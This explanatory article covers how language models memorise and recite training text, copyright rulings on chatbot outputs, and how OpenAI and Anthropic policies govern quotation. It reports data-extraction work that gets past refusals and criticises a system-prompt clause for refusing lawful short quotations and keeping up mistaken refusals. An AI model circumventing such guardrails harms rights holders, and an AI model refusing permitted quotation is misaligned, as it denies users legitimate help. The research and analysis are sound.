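# How a language model should respond when asked to reproduce copyrighted, private or hazardous text word for word

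## How a language model comes to recite a text

A large language model is a program that generates text, including the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web, which may include books, news articles, song lyrics and personal information. Most of what a model writes doesn't match any document in that collection, but some of it repeats text from those documents. A model may reproduce a famous speech perfectly, a popular novel with small errors, or a private person's email address.

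People also ask for such text on purpose, whether it is the words of a song, a chapter of a book, the record of a named person or the contents of a dangerous manual. Whoever runs the model has to decide how it should respond, and that decision depends partly on what the model can recall.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation for lawyers, gives the example of "once upon a". A model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" highest. Many words could follow "The dog barked at the", though "cat" is likelier than "moon".

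These probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step of training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that follows in the document and shifts the weights to make that token more probable. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To produce text, a separate procedure called decoding picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other methods pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers.

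The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) work through the arithmetic in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. If each correct token has a probability of 90%, a run of 50 has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a run of 100 has a probability of about 0.003%. Most tokens in ordinary prose are far less predictable than that, so a long word-for-word match almost never happens by luck.

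When the same passage appears many times in training, each copy raises the probability of the same tokens in the same order, until one continuation is much more likely than any other at every step. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. The model still produces a distribution, but in practice it is likely to output only one text or a few close variants.

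A model's weights do not store a memorised text as a separate file. Each weight contributes to many different outputs, and there is no index, so a developer cannot list the texts that a model has memorised. The usual test for a particular text is to prompt the model and compare its output with the original, but a failed attempt does not prove that the text is absent.

### Terms for recalled text

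Cooper and Grimmelmann separate three things that people often run together:

- memorisation: someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a particular training text;
- extraction: a user sets out to make the model output such a copy, and succeeds;
- regurgitation: the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it.

Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, while extraction and regurgitation happen when someone uses it. A model can hold a memorised text for years without any user seeing it. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" slightly more narrowly, only for unintended copies, and they note that researchers know little about how often these occur.

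The definitions leave "near-exact" and "substantial" open, so anyone who measures memorisation has to set thresholds. The *New York Times*'s complaint against OpenAI gives an example of a near-exact copy, in which GPT-4 continued an article on New York's taxi trade almost word for word for several paragraphs. It dropped the word "signature", replaced "priorities" with "key initiatives", and left out a passage about the city's earnings from selling taxi medallions, but did not mark the omission.

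Language models very often learn a text's facts and style without memorising its wording, which is why a model can summarise a novel that it cannot recite. *FictionalQA* (2025) is a dataset for studying verbatim memorisation separately from the memorisation of facts and style.

All of this concerns text recalled from training. A model can also reproduce supplied text, which the user has pasted in or a tool, such as a web search, has fetched. The model can copy this text from the conversation, so repeating a clause of a pasted contract is not evidence of memorisation. The output can be identical in both cases, so software that checks only the output cannot distinguish them.

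### What raises the chance of recall

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how three factors affect memorization in the GPT-Neo models, four models with 125 million to 6 billion weights that were trained on a public dataset. They gave each model the opening of a training passage and checked whether greedy decoding returned the next 50 tokens exactly.

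A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced. The sample contained far more repeated passages than the training data as a whole, so the trend with size matters here, not the absolute share. Carlini and colleagues also ruled out good guessing as the explanation. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

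Recall also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data. Models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, but it did happen, so removing duplicates reduces the risk without eliminating it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that models can memorize a passage from texts that only partly overlap, not just from identical copies.

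The third influence is the length of the opening. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when it contained 450. A longer opening narrows down which text should follow. Someone who asks for a song by its title supplies none of its words, so results from long openings do not directly predict what ordinary requests will produce.

It is hard to tell from a finished model whether it recites a passage because the passage was repeated in training or because it is simple. To separate these causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data at random, between 0 and 256 times each. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a collection of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion,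 so memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to everything else. When the insertions all fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer recalled them, but when they all fell in the last quarter, it recalled more than a model trained with them spread throughout.

In this experiment, the Hubble models recited passages from popular and obscure books about equally often when the number of inserted copies was the same, though the larger model recited popular books slightly more often. This suggests that well-known works are at risk of being recited mainly because the web holds so many copies of them and quotations from them. The Hubble models are small and were trained on a fraction of the data used for commercial models, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

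### Two hundred books in fourteen models

The most detailed evidence on particular works comes from Cooper and colleagues. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

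For each book they moved a window of 100 tokens along the text, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of a window served as the opening and the last 50 as the target. They then computed the probability that the model would produce the target exactly:

p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

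A value of 50% means the model would return the exact target in about half of attempts. A single pass over the window gives all the probabilities, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. Cooper and colleagues counted a target as extractable at 0.1% or above, which is once in a thousand attempts. Even this threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

To check that the threshold excluded lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models were trained. In one of these novels, no target had a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

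They then calculated what share of each book lay inside at least one extractable target. The table gives that share for two novels at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
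| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

A book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model memorises. Most models memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, although its average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. Results also differed between models of similar size from different companies. At the 0.1% threshold, about 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, about 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B and about 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B, though all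 three had trained on Books3.

A model that can reproduce most of a book in short pieces may not be able to generate the whole book in a single run, but Llama 3.1 70B did so for *Harry Potter*. Starting from a few words of the first chapter, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting or between American and British spelling.

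These results have limits for anyone running a chatbot. The 200 books are about 0.1% of Books3, and half of them were not chosen at random. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. They are also completion models, which continue a text and have not been trained to answer or refuse requests as a chatbot is. However, later work has extracted books from commercial systems too.

### Why recall is usually partial

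Many books, such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, fall between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* in how much of their text a model has memorized. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with openings of 800 tokens. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two stretches of the book, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. A model may therefore memorize a work's well-known lines strongly and the pages between them weakly or not at all.

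Recall also depends on position within a text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a study of models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, found much stronger recall at the beginning of a repeated excerpt than at random points within it.

A model that can no longer recall a text keeps picking probable tokens, and the result is fluent but made up. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it continued in a suitable hard-boiled voice and named the hero correctly, although his name was not in the prompt. None of the continuation was a near-verbatim match for the book, but a reader without the book could not tell. The same is true of lyrics or a statute in which three lines are right and the fourth is made up.

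A test that looks for exact matches can also miss text that a model recalls with small errors. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, includes a passage that the model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing within five small edits. Counts of exact matches are therefore best treated as minimum estimates of how much a model can recall.

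### Where a developer can set the behaviour

A developer can influence what users receive at four places: the training data, post-training, the system prompt and the output filter.

Only changes to training can keep a text from being memorised. Developers can leave the text out, remove duplicates or, as the Hubble results suggest, enlarge the rest of the training data and place sensitive material early in training. They can also change how the model learns from the data. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with a method that skips selected tokens when scoring the model's predictions, which interrupts the sequence that word-for-word recall relies on. The paper reports no verbatim recall of texts repeated up to 128 times. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that the method needs longer training to reach comparable quality. All these changes also require training the model again if a complaint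 arrives after release, which makes them a poor response at that point.

In post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to behave as an assistant, the model can learn to decline a request, summarise the work or quote a few lines. The memorised text generally stays in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe the protection this learned behaviour gives as fairly brittle, because researchers have got past it and obtained training data.

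The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the model puts before the user's messages. The instructions take effect immediately, but only to the extent that the model follows them. They can differ between products, so a publisher's archive tool could allow quotations that a general assistant does not.

An output filter, which is separate from the model, checks the finished text, for instance against a database of protected works, and blocks or rewrites what matches. It can stop a recitation only if the text resembles something the filter has been set up to find.

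Developers who release their weights have fewer options, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the original system prompt or filter. Their legal position may also differ, since courts in Germany and the UK have disagreed on whether a model can itself be a copy of its training data.

### Where the harm lies

The harm in reproducing copyrighted text depends on the wording and how much of it the model reproduces, so a short summary in new words usually avoids it. Rewording does not help with private text, because the harm comes from the facts about a person. Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies and could still retrieve the personal details. At high repetition, their larger model revealed more to someone who knew only the name when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies. Hazardous text does harm through its usable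 detail, so a loose paraphrase of a working procedure can be as dangerous as the original, while a word-for-word quotation from the same document's introduction may be harmless. A limit on the number of quoted words therefore suits song lyrics, but it would let through a home address or the one quantity that makes a dangerous recipe work.

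## Finding out what the law requires of a model's output

Copyright gives the author of a text, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over who may copy it or make it available to the public. A chatbot's reply can do both, because it creates a new copy and shows it to a user. Whether the reply infringes depends on how much of the author's own expression it contains and whether an exception covers it. If it does infringe, a court has to decide whether the company or the user is liable.

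The rules differ between countries, and a company that offers a chatbot worldwide cannot pick one country's law. OpenAI's terms of use send disputes to courts in San Francisco, but in *DHC OpenAI v ANI Judgement* (2026) the Delhi High Court took the provisional view that it could hear a claim by the news agency ANI about replies ChatGPT had generated in India.

### When a reply counts as a copy

Copyright protects an author's expression, which includes the wording and can include the selection and arrangement of the material. It does not protect facts or ideas, so a model may tell a user everything a news article reported, as long as it uses its own words.

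In the United States, a copyright owner who sues over an output has to show that it draws on the work and is substantially similar to the work's protected parts. Indian courts use a comparable test from *R.G. Anand v Delux Films*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, which asks whether someone who knew both works would get the unmistakable impression that the later one was a copy. Under that test, a literal imitation with "some variations here and there" still infringes, so small errors in near-verbatim text don't prevent infringement.

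Whether a match infringes copyright also depends on the kind of text. The Delhi court expected ANI to show a closer match than the owner of a song would need to, because a news report exists to state facts and usually involves less creativity than a lyric. Under the merger doctrine, Indian and US courts may refuse to protect the wording of a fact that can be put in only a few ways. A reply that gives a football score in the same words as a news agency probably doesn't infringe copyright.

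A close paraphrase can infringe too. In *Advance Local Media v Cohere*, news publishers gave a New York court 75 examples of alleged copying by Cohere's models, about 50 of them word for word. The court let the publishers proceed with their claim that summaries which replace the original articles can infringe. It also let them proceed with a trade mark claim over invented articles that carried their names. Neither decision means that the publishers have won, but the second shows that partial recall carries a separate legal risk when a model presents made-up text as a real publication's work.

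Lemley and Cooper cite *Tremblay v OpenAI* (2024), in which a California court dismissed the theory that every output of a model trained on a book infringes the book's copyright. The copyright owner has to identify outputs that resemble the work.

### Exceptions, and why no number of words is always safe

US law allows fair use, which courts judge case by case on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
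- the nature of the original work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work.

The third fair use factor depends on the importance of the copied text as well as its length. In *Harper & Row v Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine printed about 300 words from President Gerald Ford's unpublished, book-length memoirs. The Supreme Court held that this was not fair use, partly because the magazine had taken the heart of the book. In *Authors Guild v Google* (2015), an appeals court allowed Google to show short snippets from millions of scanned books. Google had permanently blocked some snippets and whole pages, so a reader couldn't put a book together from repeated searches. A chatbot lacks that protection if it limits the length of each reply but lets a user collect a chapter over twenty replies.

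The European Union's 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, but the EU has no general fair use rule. The public must already have lawful access to the work, the person quoting must name the author and source where possible, and the quotation must follow fair practice and be no longer than its purpose requires. The EU's Court of Justice added in *Pelham* (2019) that the person quoting must intend to enter into a "dialogue" with the work. Two lines of a song may meet these conditions in a discussion of its imagery, but probably not on their own in answer to a request for the lyrics.

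European law sets no minimum length for a copy either. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words can be a reproduction if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. An extract of that length from a poem is much more likely to qualify than one from a weather report.

A quotation limit in a company's policy is therefore a safety margin the company has chosen. It makes infringement less likely and gives trainers something to measure, but an output can still infringe below the limit or exceed it without infringing.

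A model doesn't need to limit how much it reproduces of a public domain work, or of any work when the owner has licensed the use, but which works are in the public domain varies by country. George Orwell died in 1950, so copyright in *1984* has expired in the EU and the UK, where it generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. In the United States, the novel is protected until the end of 2044. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of it, so a request to recite it is a realistic case in which the right answer depends on where the user is.

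### Song lyrics on request

The clearest ruling against a chatbot company concerns the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers came from memorisation. GEMA had tested ChatGPT without its search function, using simple requests that were not designed to trick the model.

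The court held OpenAI responsible for both the memorised lyrics and the replies containing them, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and had built and operated the models. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the user who requested an output was responsible for it. GEMA lost on one claim, that wrongly attributing altered lyrics violated personality rights. The judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

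The American music publishers Concord, Universal Music and ABKCO brought similar claims against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in October 2023, over the lyrics of at least 500 songs. They alleged that Claude recited lyrics on request and also used them when users hadn't asked for an existing song. According to the complaint, Claude produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly.

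The parties settled part of this dispute early, in an agreement that the court approved in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models and products. The publishers can notify Anthropic when they believe the guardrails have failed, and Anthropic must investigate and respond. Anthropic admitted no infringement, and the agreement did not resolve the publishers' claim about training.

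For anyone designing a model's behaviour, the agreement is a useful example of what rights owners will accept for now. It requires that the protection continue from one model to the next and that someone deal with reports of failure. It doesn't specify a number of words or require the guardrails to be perfect.

In October 2025 the court let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users. In January 2026 the same publishers filed a second suit, largely about how Anthropic had obtained its copies. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell also sued Anthropic that year.

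### News articles, recalled or fetched

In the *New York Times* case, the claim about outputs is separate from the claim about training. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 4 September 2026. The news organisations treat collecting articles, training on them, using fetched articles to answer a question and producing the final output as distinct acts of copying.

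Both sides' experts found word-for-word copying to be very rare in logs of real conversations, though tests designed to force recall gave higher figures. A low rate doesn't by itself defeat a claim about a particular article, since one infringing copy is enough. The rate matters more to fair use, where a court considers the effect on the market. US law sets statutory damages per work infringed, not per copy, so a model that reproduces many different articles once each can cost a company more than one that reproduces a single article repeatedly.

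ANI's case in Delhi depended on the difference between recalled and supplied text. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's material while the suit continues. The articles in ANI's nine examples of alleged copying dated from August and September 2024, but training of the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models involved had ended by April 2024. The models could not have memorised those articles, so the judge inferred that ChatGPT had fetched them from the web. He did not decide whether replies based on fetched text can infringe in general, because ANI had not pleaded the point.

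The judge also found that the replies were not substantially similar to the articles. The closest match was a reply about an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Indian javelin thrower. ChatGPT first summarised her remarks to the media and then, when asked for her exact words, quoted part of the interview. The judge held provisionally that the copyright in those words belonged to her and not to ANI. He also gave weight to the fact that ChatGPT had not reproduced the rest of the article.

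Comparing whole works in this way favours companies whose models quote a small part of a long text. Relying on the same reasoning would be risky in the United States or the EU, where *Harper & Row* and *Infopaq* allow a claim over a short extract.

Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* stresses that the output claim failed on the evidence and that memorisation remains a question for trial. ANI has appealed, and a two-judge bench told OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI argues that Indian law permits only fair dealing for a fixed list of purposes, not the broader fair use of US law.

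Courts may answer the question about fetched text sooner in other cases. CNN sued the search company Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 works. Rijo describes an allegation that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced a paywalled article while the publisher's subscription prompt was still on the screen. Text that a user pastes in raises less concern because the user already has it. But copying a whole protected work from a web page into a reply can infringe copyright even if the model has memorised none of it.

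### When the user forces the copy

Companies often argue that the person who extracts a text is the one who copies it. Anthropic made this argument in *Concord*, where the publishers' own requests had produced the lyrics in the complaint. OpenAI said the *New York Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had broken the terms of use. The argument has a basis in law, because US courts generally hold someone directly liable only if they did something that caused the copy.

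*ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary on the Indian case, goes further and proposes that a user who gets round a model's guardrails may be liable for publishing the result, while the developer that installed the guardrails should not be. This would reward companies for training their models to refuse. It would also leave a copyright owner with little remedy if the guardrails were weak, since one anonymous user is much harder to sue than OpenAI.

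Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer appointed to assist the Delhi court, took the opposite view, arguing that showing memorised text to the public infringes copyright even when the memorisation was inadvertent. The judge did not have to decide the point, but he distinguished the Munich case partly because GEMA had used ordinary requests, whereas he considered ANI's request for the exact words of the interview adversarial.

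That is a very broad use of the term. The judgment quotes a definition of adversarial prompts as "carefully designed inputs that manipulate model outputs", and asking for someone's exact words needs no careful design. Many ordinary users want exact text, such as a quotation or song lyrics. If such requests counted as adversarial, a company would almost never be responsible for word-for-word output. The Munich approach is a safer basis for planning. A company following it would assume that it is responsible for what its model returns to a plain request, and would treat its responsibility for text obtained by defeating its safeguards as unsettled.

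### Guardrails as part of the defence

Controls on output can also help a company defend its training, because several courts have considered what users could get from the model.

In *Kadrey v Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had post-trained the models not to output memorised text. Its expert could not get any model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, even with a method designed to force recall. The plaintiffs' expert reached 50 in 60% of tests with the most susceptible model. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books, and ruled for Meta on fair use. The test results agree with the low figures for *Sandman Slim*, whose author was the lead plaintiff, but a suit over *Harry Potter* would have produced very different evidence.

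In *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training Claude was itself fair use, but added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users. According to Intepat, the Delhi court provisionally found fair dealing partly because it accepted evidence that OpenAI trains its models not to reproduce their training material.

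The US Copyright Office took a similar position in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training. The report, which doesn't bind courts, discussed filters on requests and outputs, training that makes infringing outputs less likely, and instructions in the system prompt. The Office wrote that the third fair use factor may count less heavily against the developer if such measures effectively limit the model's ability to output protected material.

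Keeping copyrighted text out of a model's output doesn't settle whether training on it was lawful, however. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that had trained its search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. The tool did not show those summaries to users, but a district court rejected Ross's fair use defence, mainly because Ross was building a competing product. The Third Circuit appeals court later ruled against Ross too, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges explicitly said it was not a generative AI case.

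In Europe, guardrails have become a regulatory commitment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 gives them a way to show that they do. Under its copyright chapter, companies that sign commit to:

- use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way;
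- prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation;
- name a contact point and accept complaints from rights owners.

The commitment on outputs applies whether a company uses the model in its own products or supplies it to another business. A developer that filters only its own chatbot while selling unfiltered access to the same model would have difficulty showing that it had complied. The commitment covers only reproduction "in an infringing way", so a policy of refusing everything, including lawful quotations and public domain works, goes further than the code requires.

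### Whether the model itself is a copy

A court may also find that the model's weights are a copy of a work, separately from anything the model outputs. Distributing the model could then count as distributing the work, and US courts can order infringing copies destroyed.

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. That definition doesn't settle whether a model's weights are a copy when they might or might not produce the text, depending on the request and on chance. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy of a work inside a model only when someone can easily get the text out. On this test, a model trained on two novels could contain a copy of one and not the other.

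They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law, and say that no US court has yet faced the question directly. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, and says he had no clients as of July 2026.

If they are right, refusals could affect the legal status of both the model and its replies. A model that recites a novel on request would contain a copy. If post-training and filters made the novel very hard to obtain, the developer could argue that the same underlying system did not contain one. Easily made changes to a model's behaviour would then protect a company from an order against the model itself.

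The main objection to refusals and filters is that they leave the memorised text in the weights. The Munich court has already treated memorisation itself as reproduction, first in a case against OpenAI and again in July 2026 in one against Suno, whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song in compressed form with some loss of detail. On that view, the copy exists even if the model refuses to output it.

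In the UK, the High Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). It held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures, and later gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty had dropped its separate claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability AI blocked the requests that produced them, but the court still had to rule on the model.

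Ease of extraction is also hard to measure consistently. Rijo cites an experiment from January 2026 in which Stanford researchers extracted 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass any refusals. With GPT-4.1, they made 5,179 attempts and got only about 4%. Under a functional test, the first system might count as containing a copy and the second might not, and the answer could change whenever a company updated a filter or somebody discovered a new way to bypass it. The answer also depends on who is trying, because a developer's own engineers can run the weights without the filter, and so can anyone else if the weights are public.

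The Munich approach has a weakness too, because it can make a company liable for text that no user has seen or could realistically obtain. A developer that serves users in both Germany and the United States has reason to prepare for either outcome. Refusals and filters reduce infringing replies under both approaches and may help with fair use. If a court treats the weights as the copy, the developer needs a licence or a way to prevent memorisation during training. For a model with downloadable weights, these may be the only reliable protections even under Lemley and Cooper's test.

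## Writing the rule: what published policies tell models to do

Neither US nor European law sets a number of words that a model may always quote, so each company has to write its own rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs in two kinds of document. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave in general, and both companies use them in training. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps.

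The companies agree that a model should decline to recite a recent song in full but may discuss it. Their policies differ on short quotations, text the user has pasted in, and how much to leave to the model's judgment.

### Who can change a rule

In the Model Spec's version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. A higher level overrides a lower one:

- root: rules that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions, including on violating laws;
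- system: rules that only OpenAI can set or change, for instance for one product or age group;
- developer: instructions from a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models;
- user: instructions from the person in the conversation;
- guideline: defaults that context alone can override, without anyone asking.

The level matters for copyright because permission often depends on who runs the product. A newspaper that builds an archive tool on a general model may be entitled to show its own articles. If the copyright rule is at root level, the newspaper can't switch it off. If it is at system level, only OpenAI can. At developer level, the newspaper could switch it off in its own instructions, but so could a business with no licence. A company that borrows this structure could keep the rule at system level and make exceptions for customers who have shown they hold the rights.

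Text that a tool returns or a user quotes has no authority over the model. If a web page includes an instruction for AI systems to copy the page in full, the model should treat it as part of the page's content, not as an instruction to follow. A genuine open licence on the page is still relevant because it is evidence of what the law allows.

### Lyrics, paywalled articles and pasted text

Under the Model Spec's rule on creators' rights, the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" but should still try to help. OpenAI first illustrated the rule with two requests, one for a song's lyrics and one for the text of a paywalled article.

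The 2025 versions of OpenAI's policy are more detailed. They allow discussion, analysis, short quotations and public domain works. When a user asks for a whole protected work or a long excerpt, the model should decline, explain why, and offer a summary or help the user find a lawful source. The policy sets no word limit, so the model has to judge what counts as short.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that lyrics and paywalled articles are "importantly distinct" cases. There are good reasons to separate them. Many websites show the words of a popular song for free, so the model is likely to have memorised them, and the lyrics rule mainly concerns recalled text. A recent article is often too new to be in the training data, so the model usually has to fetch it, and the article rule mainly concerns what the model does with its tools. A reply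 containing the full article also gives away what the publisher sells.

One quotation limit won't suit both articles and lyrics, because fifty words are a small part of a long article but may be a fifth of a short lyric. The Munich judgment shows that reciting lyrics isn't legally safer just because they are easy to find elsewhere.

The Model Spec allows a model to translate, summarise, paraphrase or classify text that the user has provided, even if the model should not have produced that text itself. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk. The model should assume that the user has the right to supply the text, since OpenAI's usage policies forbid using the service to violate other people's rights.

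This permission doesn't apply if the user clearly intends harm, and the model must not add harmful detail that the original lacked. It also doesn't cover material that OpenAI prohibits outright, such as sexual content involving minors.

For copyright, the important distinction is between transforming a text the user supplied and extending it. A user who pastes a chapter and asks for a summary is asking the model to work on supplied text. If the same user asks for the next chapter, the model would have to recall it, so the ordinary copyright rule applies. An article that the model fetches also does not count as supplied by the user, particularly if the user would have needed a subscription to open it.

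OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version may leave out some details and that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. Anyone who relies on the published rule therefore also needs to test the model. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's review of a later version, argued that publishing a complete specification is of little use unless the company commits to keeping it complete.

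### When Anthropic prefers rules to judgment

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how its general-access Claude models should behave, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. The constitution says that Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, but also that most uses of existing works, including analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate and valuable.

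The constitution generally favours judgment over strict rules. Anthropic accepts that rules are more transparent and predictable, and that they are easier to test and harder to manipulate. Their weakness is that nobody can foresee every situation, so following a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose. In Anthropic's view, firm rules make most sense in three circumstances:

- mistakes are so costly that predictable behaviour becomes critical;
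- the model's judgment may not be reliable enough;
- without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

All three apply to some extent when a user asks for a whole song. One recitation does little harm, but a model that recites thousands of songs can expose its developer to large statutory damages. The model can't confirm that a user holds a licence. And if an excuse works, other people will learn to use it. The case for a firm rule is much weaker for two lines quoted in a review, where a mistake does little harm and a refusal prevents a use that the law often allows.

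Anthropic also warns that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn a broader lesson from it. In its example, a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A copyright rule that forbids plainly lawful quotations could have a similar effect. The risk is probably smaller when the rule is only in a system prompt, because a prompt does not change the model's weights.

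### The copyright paragraph in the Fable 5.1 prompt

Anthropic publishes its system prompts in English on documentation pages in several languages. One of these pages, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), contains the core prompt dated 1 September 2026 for Claude's website and mobile apps. The prompt's paragraph on copyrighted text is much stricter than the constitution or the Model Spec.

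Its first clause forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles "in whole or in ...". The examples include the last lines of a work, a chorus or hook, and a melody written out note by note. In effect, the quotation limit is zero, which is easy to audit because any recognisable passage from a protected work breaks the rule. The drawback is that Claude can analyse a poem's final image but can't quote the line that contains it. Read literally, the clause also forbids the brief quotations that the constitution treats as legitimate.

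The paragraph next covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Anthropic evidently doesn't want such a claim to make a protected lyric acceptable. This is stricter than the Model Spec's assumption that users have the right to supply their text. It also creates a difficulty for real songwriters, who often work line by line. The clause makes sense if Claude applies it only when it recognises an existing song, but the wording doesn't include that condition. The paragraph also doesn't cover the more common case of a user who pastes in a whole article and asks for a translation.

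After declining once, Claude keeps declining "narrower or reworded versions" of the request for the rest of the conversation. This prevents a user from collecting a text in small pieces, but it has no effect on a new conversation, and it can make a mistaken refusal last for the rest of the current one. The clause also makes sense only because the limit on quotation is zero. Under a rule that allows short quotations, a user who is refused a full lyric and then asks for one line has corrected the request, and the model should answer it.

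Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a less capable model, words a similar instruction more carefully. Its section on weapons says that "a correct earlier refusal should not be reversed by an emotional appeal". The word "correct" lets the model reconsider a refusal that was wrong. The Fable 5.1 copyright clause has no such qualification.

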